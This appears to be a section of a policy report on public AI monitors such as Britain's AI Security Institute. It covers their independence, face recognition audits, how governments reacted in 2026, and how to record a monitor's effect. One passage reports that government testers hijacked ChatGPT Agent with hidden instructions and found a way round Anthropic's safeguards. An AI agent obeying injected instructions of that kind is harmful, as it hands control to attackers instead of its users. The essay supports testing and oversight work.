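Legal protection against dismissal has limits. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, who ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it published weak employment figures. He claimed without evidence that they were rigged. Senate confirmation and a four-year term did not protect her. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with presidents over officials whom Congress had tried to protect from dismissal. An American monitor might therefore be safer inside Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress.

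Congress can also stop funding its own advisers, as it did in 1995 with its Office of Technology Assessment, which had studied new technologies for it since the 1970s. Funding a monitor for five years at a time would make cutting its budget slower and more visible, though a later legislature could still do it. A levy on developers, set by law, would protect the monitor from both a hostile budget committee and an offended company, as long as no company could negotiate its share. But the monitor's income would then rise and fall with the industry's, giving the monitor a reason to want the industry to grow.

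Appointment rules have to allow for how few people can do the work. If AISI excluded everyone who has worked for a frontier developer, it would lose some of its best testers. More practical rules would make staff sell their shares, keep them away from their former employer's models for a year or two, and make senior officials wait before joining a company they have tested.

Independence does not guarantee good work. Ministers had not interfered with the Office for National Statistics, but in October 2023 it suspended its main survey-based unemployment estimates because too few people were answering the survey.

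### Several monitors, and international ones

When a president calls employment figures rigged, economists can compare them with data from private payroll companies. AI also needs separate sources of evidence that can be checked against each other. Suppose two monitors each miss a dangerous behaviour 20% of the time. Both will miss it only 4% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but about 11% of the time if half of each monitor's misses come from a flaw they share.

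Several national institutes and private evaluators use AISI's testing software, so a flaw in it could realistically affect all their results. Using the same software makes results comparable, but agreement between two institutes is more convincing when they have written their own tasks and set up their own agents. Monitors also need separate sources of access. In September 2026, American organisations could examine Mythos 5.1 while AISI could not, but this helped the public only as far as those organisations were free to publish their findings.

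No single president could dismiss the head of an international testing body, and such a body would have less reason to favour one country's companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can already act as an honest broker because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. But testing unreleased American models requires at least the tolerance of the American government. The existing international network has not removed that problem. Britain and the United States both belong to it, yet the White House still asked companies to keep models from AISI.

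Governments could reduce the risk by agreeing on a limit to how long one country's review may delay another's. In exchange, Britain could offer its testers' expertise and its intelligence agencies' knowledge of attackers. Butcher reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards. Guaranteeing AISI two weeks with each new model before release would probably do more for its independence than another statement of shared principles.

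## Does monitoring change what companies and governments do?

Two weeks with each new model would probably improve AISI's findings, but findings protect people only if someone acts on them. The developer can quietly fix a weakness before release, or publicity can shame it into a fix it would otherwise have put off. Customers can switch to another supplier, and governments can change the law or spend money. Chemical plants and carmakers provide some evidence that publication alone can change what companies do. The best-studied AI example predates ChatGPT and concerns facial analysis software.

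### Face recognition since 2018

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess whether a face is male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each product misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but at least 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies: Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Face++.

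*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products about seven months after the original audit's results came out, and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
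| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

Raji and Buolamwini reported that all three companies named in the first audit had updated their products, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still made about as many errors on darker-skinned women as the named companies had made before it. Amazon's overall error rate was only 8.7%, so a customer who looked only at the average would have missed this disparity.

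This is good evidence that naming companies helped, but the comparison with Amazon and Kairos is incomplete. The first audit didn't test them, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The follow-up also reused the original photographs, and a company could have tuned its product to them. IBM doesn't seem to have done this very successfully, since the outside auditors found an error rate of 17% for darker-skinned women, compared with the rate of about 3.5% that IBM had reported on a similar set of its own.

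NIST ran a much larger test in 2019, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers and about 18 million photographs. Amazon did not submit its product. The task was also different: deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many algorithms wrongly matched two people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or Black as when they were white, though some of the most accurate showed little difference.

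In June 2020 IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until Congress passed a law. All three announcements came within three weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. The audits had given critics their argument two years earlier, but the protests probably determined the timing. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would withdraw the gender-guessing feature.

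A later British case is less encouraging. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that software they used to search custody photographs suggested wrong matches more often for Black people and for women. The National Physical Laboratory, a public body, had found this in tests for the Home Office. The chiefs made the software stricter, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. They reversed the change a month later because forces complained of losing leads, the Guardian reported in December 2025. By the time of that report, the Home Office had bought a replacement that had done better in an independent test.

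The customers were the police, not the people whom the software wrongly matched. Test results are most likely to influence buyers who would themselves suffer from a bad product, as a family would in an unsafe car.

### Repairs before and after release

Public testers of frontier models mostly report weaknesses privately. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of this work, which Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes as voluntary. AISI credited both companies with sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

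OpenAI reports that the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting them, but the testers combined the flaws with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and took control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a general way round them.

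These are the field's clearest cases of a public body changing a company's conduct. Each involved a specific flaw and a specific repair, and in ChatGPT Agent's case the company had underestimated the danger until outsiders demonstrated it. But the repairs were cheap and served the company's own interests. A finding that should delay a profitable product would be a harder test. In the best-known case of a shelved model, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. It released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of AISI's November tests, even though the model had scored perfectly on the hardest one.

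Rankings have had a smaller effect. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute announced that five leading companies had taken part in its index's survey for the first time. Cumming (2025) called this a win for transparency in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Answering questions is a real change for secretive companies, but it requires little of them, and the number taking part was again five in 2026.

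Companies may respond more to a regulator's questions than to a public ranking. Poireault (2026) reported in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* that ten leading AI companies committed in October 2026 to improving their data protection after a call for evidence by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office. The office can fine companies under data protection law, which gave them a stronger reason to respond. These are still pledges, and their value depends on what the office finds when it checks.

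### What moved Washington in spring 2026

The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety policies. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and withheld it from general release. On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an executive order on vetting new models. The next day the American testing centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The executive order followed in June.

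The company itself gave the warning that started this, and a different company might have released the model and said less. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that industry sources told the New York Times the administration had "sidelined" its own testing centre. Hatheway, a graduate student of technology policy at Columbia University, concluded that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives.

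AISI checked the claim by evaluating Mythos in April. It showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses, which interested other governments, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so officials had more reason to believe Anthropic once a body with nothing to sell had got similar results. It is not publicly known whether AISI's evaluation influenced the White House.

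British financial authorities also reacted quickly. The governor of the Bank of England named Mythos as a major cybersecurity risk in April. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that in mid-May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority told companies to prepare for models whose hacking abilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve".

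AISI might have been able to warn of this before Anthropic did. By February it had estimated that models' hacking abilities were improving much faster than it had thought, but it published the estimate only in May, a month after Anthropic's announcement. Ministers may have seen the estimate sooner, but Parliament and the public did not.

### What moved London in the autumn

On 4 September, in a letter published by UK Parliament, a parliamentary committee asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave Parliament AISI's figures on hacking and described incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported. He pointed to £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other on responding to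 incidents involving AI agents. The money was part of a wider defence plan, so officials may have decided on it before the incidents.

The same month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham faced questions in the Commons after Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could threaten human survival within ten years above 10%, and the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). On 22 September Parliament summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing (Koopman 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*). By then, much of the alarm rested on disclosures by the companies and their staff, though AISI had contributed measurements and an incident of its own.

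In October the government went a little further, saying it would examine how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under a cybersecurity bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that Narayan had already declined to rule out making tests before release a legal requirement. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any power to halt a model or any duty to report incidents.

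The clearest example of a public monitor reaching the top of government came at the end of that month, when AISI's directors warned Burnham directly in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee it. They also wrote that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

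Burnham had the letter published on 30 November and quoted it to a parliamentary committee. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes other influences. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis that weekend, and a cyberattack that probably used AI had just hit the pensions ministry. The Budget had already provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing and cyberdefence, so the published letter cannot have caused that spending, although AISI may have been giving ministers the same message privately for months.

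AISI has weaker links to the rest of the state. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute described AISI as disconnected from regulatory action and called for a dedicated regulator, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

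Companies can also make new promises without being prompted by a monitor's findings. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten principles for "responsible development" in December 2026, after talks that began when King Charles invited people to a meeting in Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### Two international panels

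Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and nominate an advisory panel, but the writers have the final say over the text. They time the main editions to international AI summits and publish shorter updates in between. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources publishes these updates for the country's officials and public, and its *Second key update* (2025) notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The lack of recommendations helps governments that disagree about regulation support the same document. It also makes the report's influence hard to detect, because there are no specific proposals for governments to adopt.

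The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, with at most two from any one country. The assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Each year they are to write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report and present it at a UN meeting on AI governance. The first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. It is too early to expect a law based on their work, and American opposition will limit their influence over the country where most leading developers are based.

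The International AI Safety Report has had a slight influence on AI policy in California. Governor Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of academics to advise him. Their June 2025 report drew on the international one, including its division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Newsom signed another AI safety bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto and presented it as building on the academics' advice. However, the senator who wrote SB 53 had also written the vetoed bill, so he already thought AI was risky before the academics gave their advice. The academics more likely influenced the law's content, including its emphasis on disclosure, than the decision to pass a law at all.

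### How much evidence should a government wait for?

Both sides of a dispute among researchers can cite California's lost year as support. Several of the academics who advised Newsom also wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They argue that scientific understanding should inform policy, because a law based on hype may address the wrong risk, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Governments could encourage tests before release, require more disclosure, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers from legal action by the companies whose products they study.

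Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that evidence is irreplaceable but warn that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are new, diffuse or hard to measure will fail the standard even if they are serious, and companies control much of the data that could reveal them. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s asked for more research as a way to delay regulation. They list 15 goals for policies that would produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

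The two groups want many of the same measures, and both would support a public monitor. They differ over who should have to prove their case while the evidence is still coming in. This is a version of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described, and fast progress makes it worse. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it grows almost sixfold in a year, so a careful twelve-month study would be out of date by the time it was published.

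Casper and colleagues have the better argument about duties to disclose and report, which are fairly cheap and easy to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues' caution makes more sense for a ban or a fixed technical limit. For anything in between, legislators could agree in advance which result would trigger a rule. A company could still dispute the measurement, but would find it harder to ask for another study once the result came in.

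### Keeping records that could show an effect

Most of the cases above have several plausible causes, and secrecy makes them harder to separate. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given AISI early access to their models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing. Successes can also be hard to see, because nobody reports an attack that a repair prevented. The officials best placed to describe a monitor's influence are often those who fund it.

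The US Government Accountability Office partly measures its influence by tracking every recommendation it makes and publishing the share that agencies have carried out after four years, which is usually 70% or more. An AI monitor could keep a similar log of the date it reported each weakness, the company's reply, the date of any repair, and the result of a retest. It could publish the entries after, say, 90 days, when attackers could no longer use most of them. Government departments could record which findings they had seen before a decision and what they had planned to do beforehand, which would make it harder for ministers to attribute earlier decisions to those findings.

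For minor weaknesses, a monitor could test the effect of reporting with an experiment. Suppose it finds 80 weaknesses in one company's models, reports 40 chosen at random, and withholds the rest for two months. If the company repairs 30 of the reported weaknesses and 12 of the others, reporting probably accounts for about 18 of the 30 repairs, because the company would have made roughly 12 anyway. The true effect could be larger, since repairing a reported weakness sometimes also removes an unreported one. No responsible tester would withhold a dangerous flaw for an experiment, so the monitor would have to rely on the log for the findings that matter most.
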